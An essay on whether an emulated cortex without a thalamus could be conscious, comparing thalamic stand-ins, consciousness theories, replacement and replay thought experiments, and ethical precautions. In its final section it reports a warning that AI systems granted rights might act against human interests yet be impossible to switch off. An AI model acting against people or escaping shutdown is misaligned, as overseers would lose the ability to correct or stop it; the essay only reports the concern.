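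3. **A coupling signal** acts on the layer-5 dendrites, as β does in the 2023 network, and can also give neighbouring cells some shared input. According to that model it could reproduce waking levels of complexity and integration. It would only work in neurons with active dendrites, so it could not be added to the Fugaku mouse cortex as that model stands. A single level for the whole cortex could not favour one percept over another.

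4. **A small closed-loop model** receives cortical output and responds to it. Müller's thalamus is an example, with three populations for each of 400 patches, or 1,200 firing rates in all. It could reproduce rhythms that depend on the loop and the spread of activity through matrix cells. But if 400 patches covered a human cortex, each would contain about 40 million neurons, and all of them would get much the same signal. Finer signals, such as the pulvinar's response to one grating rather than another, would be lost.

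5. **A neuron-by-neuron thalamus** could in principle reproduce everything the real one does, including the variety that Munn and colleagues emphasise. It would still need the arousal chemicals. Müller and colleagues explain that noradrenaline and acetylcholine switch thalamic cells into the steady firing typical of waking, so without them a perfectly wired thalamus might behave as if asleep.

The difference between independent and shared random spikes is easy to calculate. If *N* cells each receive input with variance *v*, and any two inputs have correlation ρ, then the variance of their average is

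*v*[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*].

For 10,000 cells with independent inputs, the variance of the average is 0.0001*v*. If the inputs have a correlation of 0.1, it is about 0.1*v*, a thousand times as large. A cortex that received only independent noise would have to produce nearly all its large-scale coordination through its own connections. It might be able to, since cortical areas are densely interconnected, but adding a small shared component to the noise would take little computation.

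The alpha rhythm is a good test of the difference between open and closed loops. In Müller's model, a signal takes 85 milliseconds to go around the loop, which corresponds to about 12 cycles a second, within the alpha range. That delay is far longer than the 6 milliseconds of travel time in the Alzheimer's model. It probably represents everything that slows the loop, because the researchers took their values from fits to human EEG. If the rhythm arises this way, an emulation driven by constant current or noise might lack it, unless the cortex can generate alpha on its own.

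Whichever of these an engineer chose for the rest of the thalamus, the senses would need their own substitute. The Allen Institute has built one for mice, as *Brain Modeling ToolKit* describes. Its model of the primary visual cortex replaces the lateral geniculate nucleus with 17,400 filters of 14 types, based on recordings from real thalamic cells. The filters turn any movie into spike trains, so researchers can show the model and a live mouse the same movie and compare how their neurons respond. The filters receive no input from the cortex, so the substitute is open-loop and leaves out the layer-6 feedback that adjusts the visual relay in a living animal.

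### The cost of a full thalamus

Adding a thalamus to a simulated human cortex would take little extra computation. By the usual estimates, only about a billion neurons lie outside the cortex and cerebellum, so the thalamus would add at most about 6% to the cortex's 16 billion. That billion is a small difference between large, rounded numbers and could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but even 2 billion would add only an eighth.

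The Fugaku run took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of 9 million neurons, and a human cortex has about 1,800 times as many. If time grew in proportion, the same machine would need about 16 hours for each simulated second of the cortex and one more hour for another billion neurons. This assumes that human neurons take no more computing time than mouse neurons, that thalamic cells make about as many synapses as cortical ones, and that the model fits in memory. The last assumption is optimistic, since Arkhipov estimates that Fugaku could hold a macaque brain of 6 billion neurons. Matrix cells might also make more synapses than average, which would raise the thalamus's share of the computing time. The 1,200 firing rates in Müller's thalamus would take almost no time by comparison.

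A billion thalamic neurons would be a modest number next to a human cortex, but they would still be more than 100 times the size of the whole mouse-cortex model.

The wiring data may be harder to get than the computing power. Large simulations can avoid this problem, as Feng and colleagues did in the LineShine model, by drawing connections at random from statistical distributions instead of measuring individual synapses. Their program can regenerate the connections from a seed number whenever a neuron fires, so it does not have to store them. Together with another saving, this cut memory use to 21.8% of the original figure. An emulation of a particular person's brain could not regenerate its connections this way, because they would be measurements that the computer had to store.

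Those measurements would be especially hard to obtain for the thalamus. The cubic millimetre of human cortex that researchers have mapped contains pieces of thalamic axons but not the cells they belong to. To find out which cortical cells each thalamic cell supplies, researchers would have to follow axons less than a thousandth of a millimetre wide over several centimetres, and a single matrix cell may branch into several areas. Mapping the thalamus alone would not be enough, because its effects depend on where its fibres end.

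An engineer who knew a thalamic cell's connections would still have to work out how it fires. According to the 2026 review by Munn and colleagues, thalamic cells vary along a continuum instead of falling into distinct types. Even the reticular nucleus has two kinds of cell, one that bursts readily and helps produce sleep spindles and one that rarely bursts. Feng and colleagues name the scarcity of large-scale recordings of individual neurons as a key obstacle to whole-brain simulation in general.

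### Comparing an emulation with a waking brain

Researchers who had built a cortex-only emulation could compare it with a waking brain using many of the measurements they already use on patients and animals. They could add up the simulated currents to estimate an EEG, calculate its spectral exponent and check for slow waves. They could measure firing rates in each layer and count how often layer-5 cells burst, which would help show whether the dendrites were coupled. They could also play the emulation the tone sequences from Tasserie's listening test if it had a substitute for the auditory relay.

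Stimulating an emulation with brief pulses would be a stronger test than recording its resting activity. In Müller's model, a 10-millisecond pulse to one cortical area caused a similar local response whether the model was awake or under simulated propofol, but the response in the rest of the network was about ten times smaller under propofol. The perturbational complexity index measures something similar in patients. An emulation might look awake at rest and still fail this test, because resting activity can be strong in each area without spreading between areas.

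Recent recordings from mice provide a single-cell benchmark for simulations of the cortex. Researchers at RIKEN recorded more than 10,000 neurons at once across more than ten cortical regions, according to JST, Japan's science and technology agency. In sleep and under anaesthesia, the neurons split into separate networks whose cells were intermixed across the cortex, but they did not split this way when the mice were awake (Brain/MINDS, *Single-cell resolution functional networks during unconsciousness are segregated into spatially intermixed modules*, 2026). A scalp EEG would not detect this pattern because neighbouring cells belong to different networks. The Fugaku model has single-cell resolution, so researchers could look for the same split in it and test whether changing its constant current makes the split appear or disappear.

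A model's match to brain data counts for more if its builders did not tune for it. Müller and colleagues took their waking settings from human EEG and scaled the connections to match brain scans, so the model's resemblance to those data is unsurprising. But the model also reproduced the forward shift of alpha activity seen in people under propofol, which they had not tuned it to do. A cortex-only emulation would need to pass the same kind of test. An engineer could tune its background input until its resting rhythms looked normal, then check whether it also responded normally to pulses, sounds and simulated anaesthetics without further tuning.

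Even a cortex that passed all these tests might not be conscious. The measurements are useful in people because researchers have checked them against people's own reports, for instance when volunteers wake from anaesthesia and say whether they had experiences. Those checks show which kinds of activity accompany experience in a complete living brain, but not whether the same activity would accompany experience in an emulation of the cortex alone.

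The sheet of layer-5 cells in the 2023 study by Munn and colleagues has values of complexity and integration that resemble those of a waking brain when β and σ are suitably high. If those values were sufficient for consciousness, turning up β could make the sheet conscious. Few people would accept that, because the sheet consists of a few thousand near-identical cells responding to noise, with no memory, senses or body. Requiring more measurements would rule out this network, but each would still measure a property that happens to accompany experience in human brains, and someone could build a simple model that has it.

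A mismatch would be more informative than a match. Suppose an emulation stayed in slow waves, its responses to pulses did not spread beyond the stimulated area, and it could not detect a change in a sequence of tones. It would then lack responses that waking human cortex produces reliably. Researchers could add the missing inputs one at a time, perhaps starting with steady excitation and dendritic coupling, and record which ones restored each response. In this way, simulation can show what the cortex needs from the thalamus to behave like a waking cortex.

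## What theories of consciousness imply for a cortex-only emulation

Whether an emulated cortex that behaved like a waking one would have experiences depends on what consciousness is. Theories differ on that, so they also differ on what a thalamus would add.

The table applies six theories to three versions of the emulation. "Cortex alone" means every input from outside the cortex is zero. The open-loop stand-in here is a version that keeps the cells excitable. Each theory's proponents wrote mainly about living brains, so most of the verdicts are inferences from what they say consciousness requires.

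| Theory | What consciousness requires | Cortex alone | Open-loop stand-in | Closed-loop stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dendritic integration | Coupled layer-5 cells whose activity spreads widely | No | Unclear | Yes, if the model cells can couple |
| Thalamocortical resonance | Synchronous activity in the thalamus and cortex | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Global neuronal workspace | Broadcasting of information across the cortex | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
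| Recurrent processing | Feedback between cortical areas | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated information | Physical parts that strongly affect one another | No, in software | No, in software | No, in software |
| Brainstem theories | Activity in the brainstem | No | No | No |

### Theories that build in the thalamus

According to dendritic integration theory, an emulated cortex with no outside input would be unconscious, because it would lack the thalamic signals and acetylcholine that normally couple the dendrites of its layer-5 cells.

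Adding a thalamus would not help if the emulation used point neurons, a common simplification in which a cell adds up all its input in one place. A point neuron responds to a combination of feedback and sensory input exactly as it would to a larger amount of either one. The theory requires a cell that treats the two differently, so the cell model needs at least separate upper and lower compartments and a variable link between them.

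If the cells had those compartments, a programmer could fix the link between them at its waking strength and leave the thalamus out, but this might not satisfy the theory. In the full theory, activity also spreads between cortical areas through the higher-order thalamus, a step that an open-loop stand-in omits. Activity could still spread through the direct connections between those areas, but the theory doesn't specify whether that would be enough.

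Suzuki and Aru speculate that all the subcortical structures involved in consciousness may act through coupling. They add that stimulating the thalamus restores consciousness only partly, which suggests that the thalamus is not enough by itself. If they are right, the thalamus matters because of its effect on cortical cells, and a stand-in with the same effect would work as well. However, they call coupling only "one of the critical points of action", which leaves room for others. Even if the thalamus matters only through its effect on the cortex, that effect may require a signal that responds to the cortex from moment to moment.

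The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás and his colleagues gave the thalamus a more central role in the 1990s, when they proposed that consciousness arises from resonance between the thalamus and cortex, especially at around 40 cycles per second. In their account, loops through the sensory relays supply the content, loops through the intralaminar nuclei supply the context, and the two combine when their signals reach the cortex together. Tasserie and colleagues quote a later statement of this view, that consciousness is "determined by synchronous activity in the thalamocortical system".

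Taken literally, this rules out consciousness in a cortex alone, because half of the system is missing. An open-loop substitute for the thalamus could send the cortex a 40 Hz rhythm, but the cortex could not influence that rhythm. A closed-loop substitute could resonate with the cortex if it included both kinds of loop.

A weakness of the theory is that synchrony alone does not produce consciousness. During generalised seizures, neurons fire intensely and in close synchrony while the person is unconscious, and anaesthetics also synchronise layer-5 cells. A defender would have to specify which kind of synchrony matters. If cortical circuits can produce that kind on their own, the case for requiring a thalamus weakens.

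### Theories that centre on the cortex

In *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, Mudrik, Boly and colleagues (2025) report on a 2022 public debate among proponents of several theories. They describe all the theories as mainly concerned with the cortex, although some also rely on its loops with the thalamus.

Stanislas Dehaene presented the global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that consciousness is a type of information processing. Many specialised processes run unconsciously at the same time. A piece of information becomes conscious when neurons with long axons, many of them in the prefrontal and parietal cortex, amplify it and broadcast it to the other processes. This "ignition" is sudden, and the resulting pattern of activity lasts about 100 to 200 milliseconds. Dehaene accepts that engineers could in principle build the same architecture into a machine.

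A cortex-only emulation would include all of the workspace's cortical neurons, and Dehaene mentions thalamic loops only as support for them. The emulation's main problem would be slow waves. The active phase of a slow wave might last long enough for one ignition, but the silent phase would then erase the pattern, preventing anything like a continuous stream of thought.

An open-loop stand-in that ended the slow waves might therefore be enough. Dehaene's group has simulated workspaces that ignite without any outside stimulus, which he compares to the flow of thoughts in a person resting with closed eyes. But Tasserie and colleagues note that simulations of the workspace include thalamic neurons as well as cortical ones, so they do not show that a cortex could ignite this way without a thalamus. The stand-in's signal could also be too strong. During ignition some workspace neurons fire while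 others fall silent, and a signal that made them all fire would leave no pattern to broadcast.

To have normal experiences, the emulation might still need a substitute for the thalamus that responds to the cortex's activity and sends signals back. If the thalamus helps determine which signals reach the global workspace, an emulation without that selection might have experiences that bear little relation to its surroundings, as in a dream.

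Recurrent processing theory requires even less of the thalamus. Victor Lamme, its main proponent, distinguishes two stages of vision. In roughly the first tenth of a second, signals sweep forward through the visual areas, which unconsciously extract features such as colour and motion. Higher areas then send signals back to lower ones, starting a two-way exchange. Lamme argues that this exchange within the visual cortex is enough for experience, even if the person never attends to or reports the stimulus.

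Recurrent processing theory requires feedback that depends only on connections within the cortex. A cortex alone would probably still lack this feedback, because slow waves would probably disrupt it much as anaesthesia does. Part of Lamme's evidence comes from anaesthetised animals whose visual areas responded to stimuli but lacked the later feedback effects. If something ended the slow waves, the theory would give no further reason to include a thalamus, though the emulation would still need some way to receive visual signals.

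The theory also implies that an emulation could have visual experiences it could not report, because consciousness does not depend on the frontal areas involved in reporting. But not every network with feedback would be conscious. Lamme links recurrent processing to functions such as grouping features into objects and inferring what an ambiguous image shows. The simulated mouse cortex on Fugaku has many feedback connections but no detailed sensory input, so it has no image to interpret.

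On higher-order theories, which Stephen Fleming presented, consciousness requires the brain to represent its own perceptual states, for example by tracking how reliable a visual signal is. Fleming expects this to involve the prefrontal cortex but thinks the computation matters more than its location. The implications are therefore likely to be the same as for the workspace theory.

### Integrated information theory and software

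Integrated information theory has the same implication for all three versions of the emulation, because its proponents deny that consciousness is a computation. They identify an experience with a structure of causes and effects among physical parts, each of which must be able to affect the others and be affected by them. The amount of consciousness depends on how much the whole specifies beyond what its parts would specify separately.

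Tononi and Koch expect almost no experience even in a perfect computer simulation of a whole brain, because the physical parts are the computer's chips, not the simulated neurons. The chips affect one another in the same limited ways whatever program they run. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) calls this position a particularly strong form of opposition to functionalism, the view that mental states depend on what a system does, not what it is made of.

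However, *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) allows that, under the theory, a silicon brain would be conscious if its physical circuits affected one another in nearly the same ways as a natural brain's neurons do. If engineers built such hardware for the cortex alone, the thalamus would matter again, but mostly as an enabling condition.

Melanie Boly, who presented the theory in the debate, says that the neurons need causal "readiness" but don't have to be active. In deep sleep, a pulse to one part of the cortex soon sets off a silent period that interrupts the exchange between areas. Under the theory, hardware that behaved this way would break up into many small systems, each with almost no consciousness. A steady current might prevent that by keeping the circuits ready to respond. A hardware cortex could even be conscious under this theory while it was nearly silent, which is not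 true of any other theory in the table.

Under integrated information theory, a hardware thalamus would be part of the conscious system only if including it increased the system's integrated information. The theory's proponents emphasise the back and centre of the cortex, where neurons form grids that suit their measure well, but they don't rule out the thalamus in principle. An open-loop thalamus could not be part of the conscious system, because influence has to run both ways. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) explains that only systems with feedback can integrate information in the theory's sense. An open-loop thalamus could still keep the cortex ready from outside the conscious system. Layer-5 coupling might matter too, since Suzuki and Aru cite modelling in which hindering dendritic integration drastically reduced the possible causes and effects within a network.

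The same theories have come up in the debate about language models. *The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of neuroscience* (Aru, Larkum and Shine, 2023) argues that language models are not conscious and probably will not be soon, partly because they lack the thalamocortical features that theories link to consciousness. They have no equivalent of two-compartment layer-5 cells, a central thalamus, a global workspace or an arousal system. The paper also cites their lack of contact with the world and of the complex organisation found in living things. Aru and colleagues do not claim that only a mammalian brain could be conscious, and they acknowledge that supporters of the workspace theory ought to regard a machine with an equivalent workspace as conscious. *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* (Seth, Block and Tononi, 2026) argues from neuroscience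 that intelligence alone is not enough for experience. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, finds it as dubious to say that AI is obviously not conscious as to say that it probably already is. A cortex-only emulation would resemble a brain much more closely than a language model does, because it would have the cortical cells and connections and lack only the structures below the cortex.

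### If experience arises in the brainstem

Some researchers think that experience arises in the brainstem or nearby structures, and that the cortex only supplies them with detailed information. *Searching in the wrong place* (2022) proposes that the cortex "streams processed information to a still-enigmatic consciousness generator", perhaps in the brainstem. If so, adding a thalamus to an emulated cortex would improve the information but still leave out the part that generates experience.

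The idea received new attention in August 2026, when the neuroscientist Marshall Devor and colleagues published a "brainstem theory of consciousness". *We May Have Been Looking For The Origin of Consciousness* (Starr, 2026) describes Devor and Mark Baron's argument from pain. Stimulating the sensory areas of the cortex can make people see flashes or hear sounds, but it rarely makes them feel pain, even in areas that are active when they are in pain. Pain also has no dedicated area of the cortex like those for vision and hearing. In earlier work from Devor's laboratory, tiny amounts of anaesthetic in one part of the brainstem made rats profoundly unresponsive.

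More evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, a rare condition in which most of the cerebral cortex never develops or is lost before birth. According to Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?*, the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker spent a week with five families of such children. The children giggled, played with toys and reacted emotionally to events around them. Merker could not believe they felt nothing, and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms says the evidence that they have feelings is the same as the evidence that dogs and cats do.

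The philosopher Matthias Michel replies that behaviour can occur without experience. Some people with damage to the visual cortex respond correctly to objects that they insist they cannot see. A child without a cortex might likewise smile without feeling anything. Solms answers that vision is the wrong model, because much of it is unconscious, whereas an unfelt feeling makes no sense. But this assumes that the children's smiles express feelings, which Michel doubts.

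Vegetative patients are difficult cases for the brainstem view. Karen Ann Quinlan kept almost all of the brainstem regions that control arousal, yet she gave no sign of awareness in ten years. If those regions generate experience, she should have had some. Supporters could reply that she had experience but no way to show it. But then the children's behaviour can't be the reason for thinking that a brainstem is enough, because the same structure would produce experience with or without the behaviour.

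The fact that brainstem damage causes coma does not help decide between the views, because the damage would cause coma whether the brainstem generates experience or only keeps the cortex running. Michel has suggested a better test, which is to stimulate structures below the cortex in someone who can no longer feel pain because of cortical damage. He says he would be "blown away" if this restored the ability. Focused ultrasound might make this experiment possible. Anil Seth, who leans towards the cortical view, thinks there is not yet enough evidence to fully support either side.

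If the brainstem view is right, an emulation would need a brainstem to be conscious, but not a cortex. Merker thinks the richness of experience comes entirely from the cortex, so an emulated brainstem alone might have crude feelings such as pain or fear and little else. Adding a brainstem to an emulated cortex would take little extra computing, because the brainstem is part of the billion or so neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum.

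### Replacing thalamic cells one by one

If consciousness does depend on the thalamus, there is an argument that a perfect substitute would work as well as the original. *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025) traces it to the philosopher Zenon Pylyshyn, who in 1980 imagined replacing a person's neurons one at a time with microchips that did the same job. Chalmers later developed the idea. For the thalamus, it would work like this:

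1. A woman is looking at a red apple. A surgeon replaces one of her thalamic cells with a chip that sends the same signals as the cell would have sent, whatever input it receives. The rest of her brain receives exactly what it would have received anyway, so she goes on saying that she sees red.
2. The surgeon replaces a second cell, then a third, and continues until no thalamic cells are left. At every stage her cortex behaves as it would have done, and so does she.
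3. An engineer replaces all the chips with one computer that runs a model of them and sends the cortex the same signals at the same times.

If the thalamus itself were necessary for experience, the woman's experience would have to disappear somewhere along the way. If it disappeared all at once, a single cell would make the difference between full consciousness and none, which is hard to believe when people lose neurons without noticing. If it faded gradually, she would at some point have only a faint experience of red while sincerely describing a vivid one, with nothing wrong in her cortex to explain the mistake. Chalmers found it much more plausible that her experience would stay the same.

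People can be badly wrong about their own experience, as when some patients who have gone blind after brain damage insist that they can see. But these patients have damage that affects their judgement, whereas the woman's cortex is working normally. Anyone who holds the strongest version of the claim that thalamic activity is part of experience, and so thinks her experience fades, must accept that no fact about her cortex, her speech or her beliefs would reveal the fading.

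Supporters of integrated information theory accept that a system's experience can change even when what it does stays the same. They can accept steps 1 and 2 if the chips affect one another and the cortex just as the cells did. They could object to step 3 because a single computer has a different physical structure, but only if the thalamus was already part of the conscious system. If it was outside that system, the swap would not change the experience.

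Others doubt that a perfect replacement is possible. Aru and colleagues argue that a neuron depends on many levels of chemistry inside the cell, and that consciousness may be inseparable from them. They compare consciousness to cellular respiration, which releases energy from food and needs real molecules, not a description of them. A chip in a living brain would have to release glutamate as well as produce spikes, because the slow receptors on layer-5 dendrites respond to glutamate. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth also questions the assumption that the right computation is enough for consciousness.

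These doubts are weaker for the thalamus than for the whole brain. Someone might think that cortical neurons need their chemistry to produce experience and still accept replacing the thalamus with chips, as most people accept a mechanical heart. But a cortex-only emulation replaces the cortex too. Anyone who thinks chips can't replace the cortex will consider the emulation unconscious, however the thalamus is handled.

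The argument also supports only an exact substitute. The chips respond to the cortex and to one another as the cells did, so they form a closed-loop substitute that omits nothing the cortex could detect. A simplified substitute would send slightly different signals, which would change the activity of the cortex and might eventually change what the woman said. The argument therefore can't settle whether a given simplification makes a difference, which has to be tested by experiment.

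### Replaying recorded activity

An open-loop stand-in could also send exactly the right signals if it had a recording of them. This possibility is the basis of a harder test. Gidon, Aru and Larkum, in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (2022), update an older thought experiment by Arnold Zuboff. They imagine recording every spike in a woman's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button to report it. Researchers then play the recording back into the same neurons:

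1. **Replay.** Electrodes force each neuron to fire exactly as it did before and override any other input. The neurons no longer affect one another, but every spike is the same, and her finger presses the button.
2. **Disconnection.** Light blocks every synapse in the brain. The replay controls all the neurons already, so the spikes do not change.
3. **Separation.** Surgeons cut out the visual cortex and keep it alive elsewhere while the replay continues in all the neurons.

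At each step the question is whether she still sees green. If spikes alone cause consciousness, she should see it throughout, and a brain whose neurons were scattered around the world could be conscious. If she loses consciousness at any step, something other than spikes must matter.

Gidon and colleagues judge that recurrent processing theory gives no reason to think the subject becomes unconscious at any step, because in that theory feedback matters for the spikes it causes. Under workspace theory she could also remain conscious throughout, though they expect its supporters to be sceptical about the later steps. Under integrated information theory she loses consciousness at step 1, because the neurons can no longer affect one another. Under theories that identify consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field, she can stay conscious until step 3, when the surgery changes the shape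 of the field.

They regard dendritic integration theory, which Aru helped to develop, as neutral. The electrodes control the cell body directly, so the upper dendrites no longer influence the output, and the theory does not specify whether that influence matters in itself or only through the spikes it produces. If only the spikes matter, a point neuron could in principle meet the theory's requirement, provided that its programmer added a rule that made it fire the same bursts as a real cell.

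Replacing the thalamus with a recording of its activity would be a much milder case, because the cortex would still compute its own states. Suppose an emulated cortex starts in the state the real cortex was in when the recording began, receives the recorded thalamic signals, and follows the rule given earlier, *x*(t+1) = *f*(*I*(t), *x*(t)). Because the starting state and every input are the same, the emulated cortex would go through exactly the activity the real cortex went through when the loop was closed, although its output would no longer affect the thalamus.

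The replacement argument therefore has an open-loop version. The woman's surgeon could replace her thalamic cells, one at a time, with devices that each played back the right spikes for the next minute. No spike anywhere in her brain would change. If her experience needs the closed loop itself, and not just the activity the loop produces, her experience must still disappear during that minute.

A toy example shows what does change. Cell A stands for the cortex and cell B for the thalamus, and each copies the other's last state, with 1 for firing and 0 for silence. On the recorded occasion, (A, B) went from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

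| State now (A, B) | Next state, both cells free | Next state, B replayed | Next state, both replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| **(0, 1)** | **(1, 0)** | **(1, 0)** | **(1, 0)** |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

All three arrangements do the same thing on the recorded occasion, shown in bold, and differ only in what would have happened if the cells had started in another state. Replaying B alone changes two of the other three rows, and replaying both changes all three. Under integrated information theory, every row matters, so these are different systems even when they behave identically.

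The 2025 follow-up from the same group makes this point with a simulation of five cortical neurons and two input cells. Green light activates both input cells and makes all five neurons fire, while red light activates only one input cell and makes one neuron fire. The researchers recorded the response to green, then added a device that injected current into a neuron only when its voltage departed from the recording. When they showed red, the device supplied the missing current and all five neurons fired. When they showed green, the voltages already matched the recording, so the device injected no current.

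The device did not change what happened under green light, but it removed every other possible response. *Does neural computation feel like something?* treats this as a problem for functionalism. If consciousness depends on the computation, and the computation includes how the system would respond to other inputs, then switching on a device that has no effect on what actually happens can change or abolish an experience.

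A functionalist could reply that the device does have an effect because it changes what the neurons can do, just as a locked door restricts someone who never tries to leave. It is strange, but perhaps not absurd, for experience to depend on such facts. A functionalist could also reply that only the causes actually at work matter, and under green light the neurons still cause one another to fire. On that view the monitored brain is conscious, but the brain in which electrodes override every neuron may not be. A cortex with a replayed thalamus would fall between these cases, because its cells still act on one another but its output no longer affects the thalamus.

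In practice, a recording would not work for long as a stand-in for the thalamus. Real cortical activity contains noise, and an emulation would never start in exactly the recorded state. If small differences doubled every tenth of a second, a mismatch of 0.1% would grow to about 100% within a second, and the recorded signals would no longer match what the cortex was doing. A closed-loop stand-in would keep responding appropriately to the cortex's current activity. So even if a loop doesn't matter in itself, an emulation meant to behave like a particular person for more than a moment may need one.

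The thought experiment also suggests a limit on how strongly a stand-in for the thalamus should drive the cortex. Gidon and colleagues point out that if consciousness depends on neurons affecting one another, a visual implant that controlled too many neurons could reduce a blind person's visual experience instead of improving it. The same would apply to thalamic input strong enough to determine when cortical cells fire. A gentle signal that makes the cells more responsive would still let them influence one another.

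### How to treat an emulation when the theories disagree

No one can yet say which theory is right, so people who build a cortex-only emulation will have to decide how to treat it without knowing whether it has experiences. They can still estimate what the chance depends on. Three conditions must hold: software can be conscious at all, experience does not need a brainstem, and whatever replaces the thalamus is good enough. If someone treats each probability as conditional on the conditions before it, the overall chance is

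*P*(conscious) = *P*(software can be conscious) × *P*(no brainstem needed) × *P*(stand-in is enough).

Suppose, for illustration, that the first probability is 0.5 and the second is 0.8. If the third is 0.05 with no input, 0.4 with an open-loop stand-in and 0.8 with a closed-loop one, the overall chances are 2%, 16% and 32%. Even a perfect thalamus could not raise the chance above 40%, because the other two conditions don't depend on it. With other numbers, the largest relative change would often still come when researchers first supply enough input to end the slow waves.

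Waking the emulated cortex is a sensible point at which to begin precautions. Before then, nearly every theory suggests that it would have little or no experience, although the evidence from disconnected hemispheres does not quite rule experience out. Once it is awake, it would be conscious under recurrent processing theory if it could process sensory input, even with only a crude substitute for the thalamus and no way to communicate. Its failure to report any experience would therefore be poor evidence that it felt nothing.

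Leaving out the thalamus would not be a reliable way to make an emulation ethically safe. Scientific American reports that at least one biotech start-up has considered growing human clones without a conscious brain, as a source of replacement bodies. The plan assumes that experience requires a cortex, which Solms and Merker dispute. An engineer who omitted the thalamus to run experiments freely on an emulated cortex would be making a similar assumption, that experience requires a thalamus. If Devor and Baron are right about pain, a cortex-only emulation could not suffer, but adding an emulated brainstem could make suffering possible.

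The emulation's testimony would not settle whether it was conscious. If it could speak, a faithful copy of an adult's cortex would probably say that it was conscious, because the original person would have said so. According to integrated information theory, it would say this without experiencing anything. Unusual reports would be more informative. If it complained that it could recognise objects but that nothing looked vivid, and the complaint disappeared when researchers improved the stand-in for the thalamus, they would have learned something about what the thalamus contributes, at least to what the emulation says.

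Aru and colleagues argue that a language model has no "skin in the game", because nothing real happens to the software when someone switches it off, whereas an organism dies if it stops maintaining itself. Some might extend this reason for not worrying about language models to emulations. It may be a good reason to doubt that a model cares about being switched off, but it is a weaker reason to dismiss suffering in an emulated cortex, because pain is bad for whoever feels it even if they are in no danger.

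Treating an unconscious emulation as a person would also have drawbacks. Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* warns that if people give rights to AI systems, they may be unable to switch them off even when the systems act against human interests. The 2025 replay study concludes that the greater risk is attributing consciousness to machines that lack it. But that conclusion is partly about programs designed to seem human. People would have better reason to suspect that an emulation has experiences, since it would reproduce the part of the brain that is essential according to most theories.

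Some precautions take little effort and do not require giving an emulation any rights. Researchers could keep waking runs short, avoid inputs that would cause a person pain, give the emulation some way to communicate, and save its state instead of deleting it. Gidon and colleagues observe that on some theories, replaying the recorded brain activity of an animal in agony would make it suffer again, while on others the replay would be equivalent to complete anaesthesia. Until researchers know which theories are right, they should not replay an emulation's distress without a good reason.
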